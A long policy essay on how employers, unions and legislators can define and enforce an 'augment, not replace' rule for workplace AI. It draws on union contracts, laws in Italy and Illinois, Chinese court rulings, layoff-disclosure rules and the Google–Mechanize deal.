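Suppose the claims handlers at the hypothetical insurer have 100 interactions with an AI assistant in a day, and their employer times their work. The employer finds that the assistant does nearly all the work for the tasks in the first two rows below and saves the handlers some time on the third. Asking it about a clause takes as long as looking the clause up, and having it check a letter saves no time.

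| What the handlers do | Number | Anthropic | Jadhav and Danve | *Atlas* rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a finished letter | 30 | Automation | Automation | Substitute |
| Paste in error messages until a form goes through | 20 | Automation | Augmentation | Substitute |
| Revise a letter with the assistant | 25 | Augmentation | Augmentation | Augment |
| Ask what a policy clause means | 20 | Augmentation | Augmentation | Neither |
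| Have the assistant check a letter | 5 | Augmentation | Augmentation | Neither |
| Augmentation share | 100 | 50% | 70% | 25% |

The choice of weighting widens the range further. Suppose the insurer treats the letters and forms as one task, with 80 interactions, and the policy questions as another, with 20. Under Anthropic's rule, 37.5% of the interactions in the first task and all of those in the second are augmentation. A simple average of the two tasks gives 69%, compared with 50% when every interaction counts equally. Under Jadhav and Danve's rule, the simple average is 81%.

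The insurer could therefore publish any figure from 25% to 81% without misdescribing any interaction. A rule that sets a minimum share of augmentation would have to fix the categories, weights and unit of counting in advance, or the company would be tempted to choose the method that makes it look best. The amount of work each interaction saves would also matter. A request for a finished letter might save an hour's work and a policy question two minutes, yet each counts once.

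### What to record besides the logs

None of these percentages shows whether the insurer still employs 400 handlers. For that, it needs staffing records that begin well before it introduces the system, so that it can compare staffing before and after.

| Record | What to write down | Test it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Paid hours on each task, including contractors' hours and time spent checking AI output | Task test and jobs test |
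| Vacancies | Every post that falls empty, and whether the employer refills, moves or abolishes it | Jobs test |
| Pay | Each person's pay, and starting pay for the same job | Expertise test |
| Sign-off | Who approves each decision, how long they take and what they change | Decision test |
| Training of juniors | How many join, what work they do and how many reach the next grade | Expertise test |

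Hours worked can mislead because demand also changes. If claims handlers work 10% fewer hours and customers make 10% fewer claims, AI may have had no effect. Comparing people's hours with the software's would mislead even more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. That ratio is weak evidence of replacement, since an agent's hour may produce something no employee would have had time to make. Code per employee and sales per representative also rose.

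Vacancies need their own record because, as the payroll data on young workers showed, hiring can fall without layoffs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described the same pattern, though as Anthropic's customers these companies may be further along in adopting AI than most. A list of vacancies still misses the effect if a manager expects the software to handle next year's extra claims and never asks for another handler. A post may also stay empty because business is bad.

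Average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. A team with five juniors on $40,000 and five experienced handlers on $60,000 has an average salary of $50,000. If two juniors leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the average rises to $52,500, which could be mistaken for a reward for expertise. Tracking the same people's pay over time avoids this mistake, and starting pay shows whether the employer now values new recruits' skills less.

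A signature shows only that somebody approved a decision. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. People in that position will probably approve a lot of work they haven't read. Counting how often a reviewer changes the AI's output helps a little, but a low number could mean either that the AI is very good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The employer could tell which is true by slipping in some cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

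Junior hiring figures are easy to misread in a growing company. At Anthropic, junior positions have made up a smaller share of technical hiring as the use of agents has expanded. But if a company hires 40 juniors among 100 recruits one year and 60 among 200 the next, the share falls from 40% to 30% while the number of juniors hired rises by half. Training hours can also mislead, because a company may add courses while the software takes over the easy cases on which juniors used to practise. The number of juniors who reach the next grade is a better measure, though it takes years to collect.

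Job descriptions can give an earlier warning. Anthropic estimated how much schooling each O\*NET task requires, then looked at what would remain of each occupation without the tasks people already use Claude for. Travel agents' work would become less skilled, because they would lose itinerary planning but still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts, which would make their work more skilled.

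An employer could do the same with its own job descriptions, but schooling is a poor measure of expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker requires little formal education by this measure, yet electricians' pay depends on knowing how to do it. Asking experienced staff which tasks take longest to learn would probably work better.

The employer owns nearly all of these records, so a worker or union could use them to prove a breach only with a contractual or legal right to see them.

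## Writing the rule into contracts and law

A contract or statute can give people outside a company the right to see its records and can make a breach expensive. Its wording determines what anyone enforcing it has to prove. If a rule forbids job losses caused by AI, a union has to show what caused them, whereas under a rule requiring one operator for each crane, it only has to count operators and cranes.

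### What unions have negotiated

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) collects technology provisions from more than 175 US union agreements, after a review of over 500 contracts for the UC Berkeley Labor Center. Kresge told Malone, a newsletter writer for the news site Technical.ly, that provisions now often deal with process. Workers want notice before a new system arrives, information about how it works, and a formal role in discussions about its use. Other clauses apply after the system is introduced, and cover matters such as retraining, job protection, limits on surveillance, or a human role in decisions about safety and discipline. Some stop employers from blaming staff for an automated system's errors.

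The inventory is a reference work for negotiators, so it is better evidence of what unions can obtain than of how often they obtain it. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) gives a rough idea of frequency for software that monitors or manages workers, based on a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on such software, most often a duty to notify workers. More than 40% didn't know what their contract contained, so the true share may be much higher.

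Explicit AI clauses are spreading too. The NewsGuild, a union of journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts that include them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them, and requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying a new AI tool. I expect the notice and negotiation requirement to provide most of the protection, because an arbitrator can check the date on a letter much more easily than whether a tool "supports" anyone.

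### Bans on displacement and layoffs

The contract at Solid State Books in Washington, DC, has an unusually plain ban on displacement by AI. Seven booksellers there ratified the three-year agreement on 13 July 2026 (UFCW Local 400, 2026). The national union supplied the AI clause. UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) summarises it as allowing AI to enhance the employees' work but not to replace or displace human labour. The contract sentence the union quotes is narrower, saying that the shop may not terminate, lay off or demote an employee, or cut their regular hours, "as a result of" introducing AI or using it more.

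The summary describes a protection for human labour, but the quoted sentence protects only the shop's current workers. Suppose the bookseller who orders stock moves to another city, and the shop gives the ordering to software instead of hiring someone. Software has then displaced human labour, but nobody has lost a job or any hours. The same contract raises the shop's minimum staffing level, which might prevent this. Without that provision, the shop could reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave.

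Eastern Illinois University accepted a similar ban in 2026 with a harder standard of proof. AFT (2026), a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers for its local unions, reproduces the wording. The university first assures staff that generative AI will serve "to support Employees' expertise, not replace it", which is close to IBM's 2017 wording and about as hard to test. The more useful operative sentence bars the university from eliminating union positions through layoffs, or reducing anyone's appointment level, as a "direct result" of using generative AI.

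The word "direct" leaves the university a loophole. It could buy an AI tutor, merge two tutoring centres a year later because both are quiet, and then lay off staff as a result of the merger. The union would have to show that the merger was a pretext, or persuade an arbitrator that one intermediate step doesn't matter. The phrase "through layoffs" also lets the university leave a retiring lecturer's post empty. The Solid State clause is the better model because it omits "direct" and also covers demotions and lost hours, but it doesn't cover unfilled vacancies either.

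The City University of New York's contract requires the instructor of record for every course to hold an instructional staff title, whatever form the course takes, and it doesn't mention cause. A union can check compliance against the course list in an afternoon. The university could still comply by putting one instructor in charge of 500 students and leaving software to teach and mark, so the clause needs a limit on class size to protect many jobs. Illinois's HB1859, which AFT lists, has the same weakness, because it only stops colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member.

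### Bans on machines that work alone

USMX's *Master Contract* covers dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts until September 2030. The employers' alliance and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) signed it in March 2025. It forbids fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract, which ran to 2024, already had this phrase, according to FreightWaves' *ILA*.

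On its own, this is a weak protection. To prove a breach, the union would have to show that no person interacts with the machine at all. An employer could comply by having one person watch twenty cranes and step in when one gets stuck.

More specific rules in the same contract close much of that gap. Remotely operated cranes may not load or unload ships from the quay. Newly installed yard cranes, which stack containers, may be operated remotely, but an ILA member must control the movement of the cargo. A terminal serving ships and trucks at the same time needs at least one operator per machine. A breach of these rules can be proved by looking at the terminal, without deciding whether a crane augments its operator. But when a terminal is serving only ships, the one-to-one rule lapses, and local negotiators set the number of operators with approval from both national bodies.

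For other technology, the contract relies on a procedure:

1. The employer notifies the union in writing before it buys anything.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearings.

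The union therefore can't veto a system, but it can delay one for about seven months plus the hearings. A separate route covers minor technology that doesn't change staffing, job functions or hours, which the committee's two co-chairs, one from each side, can approve within 15 days. The co-chairs still have to judge what counts as minor, but the contract gives them a deadline.

The ILA can also demand an audit, by a jointly chosen auditor, of any system that has been through the procedure. If the audit finds a violation, the employer pays $10,000 a day into a dockworkers' benefit fund. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, dockworkers may lawfully refuse to work. Few of the company promises about augmentation come with comparable enforcement.

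### Notice, retraining and severance

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers, decided that bargaining over one technology at a time would not work. In 2018, when contracts for nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union won a general procedure for handling new technology. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes the terms. Management gives up to six months' notice of a new technology, explains what it does and negotiates before using it. Jobs that the technology creates stay in the union. The employer pays for training, and displaced workers get severance and a right to be recalled. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights.

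The contracts cover both "labor-replacing" and "labor-transforming" technology, so nobody has to decide which kind an app is before the duty to negotiate begins. This matters for workers such as hotel housekeepers, who used to plan their own routes from a paper list. Then an app began assigning them one room at a time, and they had to push heavy carts back along the same corridors. The app didn't eliminate anyone's job, so a ban on layoffs would not have helped them.

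A breach is easy to prove if management launched a system without notice. But an employer that gives notice, bargains in good faith and pays severance can replace people without breaking the contract, so these clauses make replacement slower and more expensive. An employer could also try to pass off a major change as a routine software update. This is a greater risk with AI than with robots, because a vendor can add a new capability overnight. Harrison's account comes from a left-wing newspaper and summarises the union's research, so it probably shows the clauses at their best.

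### Laws that limit AI to a supporting role

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 comes closer than any of these contracts to turning "augment, not replace" into a legal rule. Article 13, in the Italian text published by Finanza e Fisco, limits AI in intellectual professions such as law to instrumental and support activities and requires human work to prevail. In *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, Ingrao and Marinelli interpret this to mean that AI may help with human intellectual work but never substitute for it. Professionals must also tell clients, in clear and simple language, which AI systems they use.

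The article gives no way to measure whether human work prevails. If a lawyer's software drafts a 30-page contract in two minutes, and she spends three hours checking it and rewriting two pages, human work prevails by time spent but the software's work prevails by pages written. If the value lies in her noticing one unenforceable clause, human work prevails again. To prove a breach, a client would need the lawyer's drafts and time records, which she owns.

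The article also compares a professional's work with the software's, so it does little to protect her staff. She could dismiss the two juniors who used to write first drafts, and her own work might still prevail over the software's. The disclosure duty is probably easier to enforce, because a client either received the information or didn't.

Article 11 of the same law covers workplace AI generally and lists several aims for it, including better working conditions, protection of workers' health and higher productivity. Ingrao and Marinelli think it more reasonable to treat these aims as guidance than as limits on the employer, because a strict reading would outlaw harmless uses that fall outside the list. A strict reading might also achieve little, since an employer could defend almost any system as a way to raise productivity.

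Illinois chose a much smaller target. Its law on AI in therapy, which took effect in August 2025 according to Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), lists what the software may and may not do. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, a licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support, and stays fully responsible for the results. The therapist may not let AI:

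- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Investigators have to establish what the software did, which they can often do from its records, but they don't need to show that any therapist lost work.

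The ban on therapeutic communication probably protects the most jobs, even though the law's stated purpose is to protect clients. If only a person can talk to clients in therapy, a clinic that wants to hold more sessions needs more therapists' hours. Requiring approval of treatment plans protects far fewer jobs, because one therapist could approve many plans. The law doesn't protect the clinic's receptionist or billing clerk, because it permits AI to do their tasks.

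The exceptions will attract companies that want to avoid the law. It doesn't apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that don't "purport to offer therapy". The seller of a chatbot could market it as a self-help resource, and the state would then have to argue that conversations about a user's depression are therapy.

### Dismissals in China

Chinese courts have reached similar results with ordinary labour law. According to Caixin Global (2026), an employer can end a contract by agreement, for misconduct or incompetence, or after a major unforeseeable change, with 30 days' notice or severance. Several employers have argued that AI was such a change.

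Employers in China have lost cases over dismissing workers they replaced with AI. In a Hangzhou case, a company offered an employee named Zhou another post at much lower pay and then dismissed him. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court limited "major change" as a ground for dismissal to events such as a relocation or merger. The court also found the pay cut too large for a reasonable reassignment. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that an arbitration panel in Beijing had already ruled for a data-mapping worker because switching to AI was the company's own business choice.

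In a third case, in Guangzhou, a graphic designer, Wei, had worked at a technology company for more than three years when AI took over his work. The company paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay another 35,000 (about $5,200). Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that employers can't shift the risks of normal technological updates onto employees. Companies should first offer retraining or another position.

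In these rulings, the courts rejected only the reason the companies gave for ending the contract and left them free to keep using the software. The cases were easy to prove because the employers themselves had blamed technology. Lawyers will presumably advise other employers to give a different reason. The Hangzhou court came close to suggesting one when it noted that the company's grounds didn't include "business downsizing or operational difficulties" (Fortune, 2026).

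The sums are also small. Wei's total of 76,000 yuan (about $11,200) may be much less than a company saves by replacing a designer. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks both the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Still, the rulings sensibly put the burden of proof on the employer. The Hangzhou company had to show that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform, and it couldn't.

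### Proving that AI was the cause

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts counted by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas (Giella, 2026: *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Since March 2025, New York State has required employers that file notice of a mass layoff to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, which technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reports.

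The two counts cover different places and periods, so both could be accurate, but incentives probably explain some of the difference. A company that credits AI for its layoffs may impress investors, and Axios reports that some use it as a pretext for that reason. Saying the same on a government form brings no reward and might attract a legal challenge from a union. A clause that depends on the employer's own account of the cause could therefore catch companies that exaggerate AI's role and miss those that don't disclose it.

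California followed New York on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring extra disclosure for mass layoffs caused by AI. The law leaves existing penalties and coverage thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). New York's legislature went further in June and passed a bill that would require annual reports on AI's effects on hiring and business practices. The bill would cover businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

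Annual reports would cover jobs lost through attrition, which layoff notices can't. If 10% of the hypothetical insurer's claims handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, its staff of 400 handlers will shrink to about 292 after three years, a loss of more than a quarter without any layoffs or notices. Nobody can easily complain, because the handlers who left chose to, and the people the insurer would have hired don't know who they are.

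Even honest employers would struggle to say how many jobs AI had eliminated. Suppose the insurer receives 10% fewer claims in the same year that AI cuts the time per claim by 10%. It now needs 324 handlers (400 × 0.9 × 0.9), 76 fewer than before. Either change alone would have eliminated 40 jobs, so AI's share is 40 if it is counted first and 36 if the fall in claims is counted first. A judge could defend either number, and would still have to decide which of the 76 people lost their jobs "as a result of" AI.

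A drafter can make this easier in two ways. The rule could presume that any layoff among handlers within a year of a launch resulted from the software unless the insurer proves otherwise, so that the party with the records has to produce them. Or it could leave out cause and set staffing levels, as the dockworkers did with one operator per machine. That is simpler to enforce, but requiring a fixed number of jobs can become absurd if the customers leave. A ratio avoids this because the required number of operators falls when the terminal runs fewer machines.

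### Remedies that need no line between uses

Some economists and unions would rather change the conditions under which employers choose, for example through taxes. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and software that does the same work costs $52,000. A 10% payroll tax, which applies to the worker but not the software, raises the employer's cost for the worker to $55,000 and makes the software cheaper. If the government moved enough of the tax burden from wages to profits, this employer would keep the worker, and no official would have to classify the software as augmenting or replacing workers.

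In the same example, no plausible payroll tax cut will save the job if the software costs $5,000. A tax on automation could be much larger, but it would require a definition of automation, which brings back the original problem.

The dockworkers have a private levy that avoids some of these problems. Since 1960, their employers have paid royalties on containerised cargo that ILA members didn't pack or unpack. There are now four such royalties, totalling $4.50 a ton, or $90 for a container with 20 tons of cargo on a full container ship. Two pay for extra wages and two for health care. Employers can use as many containers as they like, and workers share in the savings. The levy depends only on who packed each container. An insurer could similarly pay a few dollars into a staff fund for each claim that software settles alone. It could avoid the levy by having a handler click "approve" on each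 claim, but then it would have to pay the handler.

Stronger bargaining rights also avoid the need for a general definition, because each union can decide what to protect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) recommends bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier for workers to organise. It argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs. The case for legislation is strongest where unions represent few workers. They represent 11.2% of American workers, according to Axios, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. The hypothetical insurer's handlers would probably have no union to negotiate the clauses described here.

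Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, thinks this is the wrong approach. In a statement that Malone quotes, he warns that union efforts to limit AI-driven productivity will slow wage growth, and he wants unions to push for better programmes for displaced workers instead. The Economic Policy Institute agrees with him at least on the need for such programmes, since the first brief in the same series was about unemployment insurance and the safety net. These programmes help workers whose jobs were quietly eliminated as much as those whom AI demonstrably replaced.

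These remedies affect how often employers find replacement worthwhile and how much replaced workers lose, but a manager can't use them to decide whether to approve a particular system. A company that has promised "augment, not replace" still needs a rule for its own decisions.

### One clause from existing parts

Nearly every part of a workable clause already exists somewhere. For the insurer's claims handlers, it could read like this:

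1. The insurer will give the union six months' notice before it buys or substantially changes any software that replaces or transforms handlers' work.
2. It will not launch the software until both sides agree how many handlers it needs per 1,000 open claims. If they can't agree within 120 days, an arbitrator will decide.
3. It will not dismiss or demote a handler, or cut their hours, as a result of the software.
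4. A handler will review and approve every refusal of a claim.
5. It will retrain handlers whose tasks disappear, at its own expense, and offer them work at similar pay.
6. Handlers' pay will follow a fixed scale based on years of service.
7. An auditor chosen by both sides may inspect the staffing records and the software's logs. The insurer will pay $10,000 into a staff fund for each day of a breach.

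The sixth part comes from the dockworkers' wage scale. In the year starting October 2026, a new dockworker earns $30 an hour and one with four years' service earns $54, whatever equipment they use.

| Part | Model | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | UNITE HERE, dockworkers | The union finds out after the launch, when the insurer has already paid for the software and reorganised the work |
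| 2. Staffing ratio | Dockworkers | The insurer leaves vacancies unfilled and has about 292 handlers after three years |
| 3. Ban on layoffs | Solid State Books | The insurer keeps the ratio but swaps experienced handlers for cheaper recruits |
| 4. Human approval | Illinois | The insurer employs enough handlers, but the software refuses claims and nobody answers for the refusals |
| 5. Retraining at similar pay | UNITE HERE, Hangzhou ruling | The insurer moves handlers to badly paid posts and waits for them to resign |
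| 6. Pay scale | Dockworkers | The software supplies the know-how, and the insurer hires new handlers at a much lower rate |
| 7. Audit and penalty | Dockworkers | Only the insurer knows whether it kept the ratio, and breaking it costs nothing |

The ratio also makes the phrase "as a result of" in the third part matter much less, because an auditor can find a shortfall without establishing what caused it. Suppose the insurer has 20,000 open claims and agrees to employ 20 handlers per 1,000, or 400 in total. If claims fall to 18,000, it needs only 360. If the payroll then shows 330, the insurer is 30 short.

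This clause would be expensive. An insurer whose software halved the work would have to persuade the union or an arbitrator to lower the ratio, and would probably have to offer shorter hours or higher pay in return. A rival without a union could cut its staff and prices immediately. If customers switched to the rival for its lower prices, the insurer would have fewer claims and could lay off handlers without breaching the ratio.

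## Deals and disputes in which the principle was tested

Employers and unions have discussed a principle like "augment, not replace" when bargaining over AI, and a few technology companies have had the chance to turn down business because of it, though no employer has signed the insurer's clause. To judge whether the principle changed anything, we need to know what each side wanted beforehand, what it accepted, and whether anyone has since acted differently as a result.

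### Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions

Kaiser Permanente is an American non-profit that provides health insurance and care and has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached an agreement on AI. The researchers sat in on the talks, but not on management's private meetings.

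An agreement was more likely at Kaiser than almost anywhere else in the United States. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, and they set up a separate negotiating group for AI, with seventeen people from each side. The group met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in total. It used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before they negotiate terms.

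Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions settled the text of *AI and Technology* (2025) on 22 August. It requires AI to "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". "Complement" has its everyday meaning here, and the text doesn't promise that AI will raise demand for the staff's labour.

The wording came out of an argument about whether staff could override an AI system's recommendation. Management said the law already requires licensed clinicians to make the decisions and answer for them. The unions asked about unlicensed staff, whom they also represent and whose experience might lead them to disagree with the software. The negotiators eventually replaced "override" with "complement" and added "professional practice" to cover staff who aren't clinicians.

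The sentence also provides for "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". That is close to a right to override, but nobody has settled who decides what is appropriate. If scheduling software gave a frail patient a 7 a.m. appointment across town and a clerk moved it, she could cite "the ability to intervene", but her manager could cite "as appropriate" and tell her to follow the software.

The longest disagreement was about when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", meaning the moment somebody defines the problem a tool is supposed to solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when planning the rollout, after Kaiser had chosen the tool. The table compares the unions' main requests with the final text.

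| What the unions asked for | Management's objection | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A say from the moment somebody defines the problem | Units make technology decisions separately, and some are confidential | Employee input at stages that "may include" identifying the problem |
| Protection for staff who disagree with the AI | The law already gives licensed clinicians the final decision | AI complements their judgment, and people can intervene "as appropriate" |
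| A full list of the AI tools in use | It may not be feasible | A task force discusses current and planned technology |
| Seats on the existing technology committees | Members discuss finances and need specialist knowledge | A separate task force makes recommendations |

One management negotiator objected that "inception" was too hard to define, because ideas and pilots start in many places, and that the word would lead to many grievances. He was probably right about the word, but the dockworkers and hotel workers avoided this problem by requiring notice before the employer buys or uses a technology. Kaiser's text sets no such deadline, so staff have only the notice and bargaining rights already in their local contracts.

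The task force has five members each from the unions and management, and deals with projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. Kaiser doesn't have to follow its recommendations, or wait for one before launching a system. Even if the task force had the power to decide, the unions couldn't outvote management. The task force's expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation of AI, and none involves deciding against a system.

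The other half of the agreement may do more for workers. Kaiser has more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which front-line staff and managers from the same department meet to improve how they work. The agreement provides these teams with training in innovation and a way to spread their ideas to other regions. A tool that nurses asked for, to solve a problem they described, is much more likely to help them, though it could still replace other workers.

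Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but write that its preamble, which contains the "complement" sentence, "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". This criticism is more believable because they had reasons to be generous. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with his framework for involving workers, and both could comment on a draft of the study.

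The negotiators hardly discussed job losses, because an older agreement already covered them. Early in the partnership, Kaiser accepted limits on layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology, and those limits still apply. If Kaiser bought software that could do the work of thirty schedulers, a union lawyer would rely on that agreement and probably not on the word "complement" in the AI text. The AI text refers to the older agreement as guidance that the parties have already agreed on.

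Kochan and colleagues themselves raised the difference between augmenting and automating. The group had considered making an existing joint task force on affordability responsible for AI, and the researchers worried that a body looking for savings would choose tools that displace people. They never heard a negotiator mention this concern. The group had also read about scorecards that two other hospital systems use to pick tasks for automation. The scorecards rate how well automation fits the task, how much effort it takes and how much value it creates, but not what happens to the people who do the task now.

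Something like the slogan turned up once, when a small group asked an AI tool for a poem about AI in healthcare and one line of the result was "Let AI elevate, not replace."

The two sides then fought over pay for months. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. In January 2026, one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in California and Hawaii, began a strike that lasted four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues and five according to Kaiser. During that strike, Kaiser moved the remaining issues from national to local bargaining, so the parties attached the AI text to each local contract.

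In *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (16 April 2026), Kaiser Permanente welcomed the ratification of 52 contracts with a 21.5% pay rise, which it had first offered in October. The statement covers pay, benefits and career development but doesn't mention AI. Neither account connects the strikes with AI.

The talks changed how Kaiser consults its staff. Management first argued that the existing processes were enough, but it ended up with a new national body. There is no comparable evidence that the word "complement" has had an effect. Kochan and colleagues don't report any system that Kaiser has rejected, delayed or redesigned because of it. It may be too early to tell, because in July 2026 they were still advising the parties on whom to appoint to the task force.

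### Hollywood's writers and actors

Hollywood's writers had a much worse relationship with their employers, but they got more precise terms. When talks broke down in May 2023, the Writers Guild of America published its proposals next to the studios' replies. The guild had asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts or as source material, and not to train AI on its members' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

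After a strike of 148 days, the studios accepted most of it:

- AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't treat its output as literary or source material.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio consents.
- A studio has to tell a writer if it hands over material that AI generated.

The guild didn't get its ban on training. It only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it.

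The first term is the most useful to a drafter. Without it, a studio could have software write a poor script, then pay a person a rewriting fee to fix it and give them less of the credit. Under the 2023 terms, the software's draft can't reduce the writer's credit or minimum fee, so the studio has less reason to generate one. The term can be applied without deciding whether the software augmented the writer. The same contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, a rule roughly like the operator rule for cranes.

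These terms protect writers whom a studio hires but give much less help to those it never hires. The actors' contract has a similar gap. After its own 118-day strike, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule that studios need a performer's consent to make a digital replica. If a studio makes the replica as part of a job, it pays for the days the actor would have worked. Protection is weakest where replacement is most complete, when a studio invents a performer who resembles nobody in particular. In that case, the studio mainly has to notify the union and bargain.

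Still, Hollywood is the best evidence that such a demand can change an outcome, because the studios' position before the strikes is on record and the final terms are very different. Kaiser's task force looks more like the annual meetings the studios first offered, but it has better resources and a wider remit, and Kaiser's staff already had protection against layoffs.

The writers went nearly five months without work to win temporary terms. Their contract expired on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June, so both unions had to bargain over AI again.

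### Google and Mechanize

Three former researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, launched the San Francisco startup Mechanize in April 2025. Its website describes its long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). If "augment, not replace" ever stopped a technology company from making a deal, Google's proposed deal with Mechanize would be a likely example.

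In early August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), Google would hire some of the startup's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Both companies declined to comment. That figure covered the whole arrangement, so Google might split it among licence fees, salaries, founders and investors.

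Google has completed its hiring deal with Mechanize, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider's account of 12 September. The co-founder Tamay Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, since August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved with him. Mechanize continues under another chief executive. IT之家 doesn't give a final price.

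Judging by the coverage in IT之家 and The Next Web, the principle played no part in the deal. Both attribute the deal to Google's models having fallen behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at writing software, and neither reports anyone, inside or outside Google, raising augmentation as a reason for or against it.

Google knew the argument, because about a year earlier one of its senior executives, James Manyika, had co-written an Atlantic essay with the economist David Autor on automation and collaboration. One example was CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. When it disagreed with a radiologist, she could only choose between its best guess and her own judgment. Manyika and Autor wanted tools that would help the radiologist and the AI reach a better diagnosis together. But the essay didn't commit Google to anything.

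The form of the deal also left few openings to object. By hiring people and licensing technology, Google avoided the antitrust review that a takeover would have attracted. A review would have given unions a chance to raise augmentation publicly, even though competition officials wouldn't have asked about it.

Mechanize's investors don't seem to have minded its goal either. They include Nat Friedman, who used to run GitHub, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The startup's plans were public, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) had reported the hostile reaction to them within days of the launch. The next year Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million.

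Any of the four tests would have been difficult to apply to this purchase. Mechanize makes training environments, each with a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether an AI agent has completed the task. A model trained on them could be used in a coding assistant or in a system that replaces a programming team. No employer had yet decided which, so there was no job to use as a baseline.

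The founders have published their reasons for thinking that the choice doesn't matter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between automating jobs and assisting workers "a false choice". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.
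2. Societies can give up a technology only if something else does the job about as well. They could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else matched them.
3. Full automation has no good substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.
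4. AI will therefore augment people only while its abilities are limited, and systems that replace them will win in the end.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He reads the essay as advice to join whatever you can't beat, and argues that differential technology development (speeding up some technologies relative to others) is achievable.

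A drafter doesn't need to settle that dispute. Barnett and colleagues argue that somebody will build these systems, but they accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which is all a deployment rule requires. The dockworkers' contract keeps fully automated cranes off the terminals it covers until 2030, though it doesn't prevent anyone from inventing them. That delay matters a lot to a crane operator nearing retirement.

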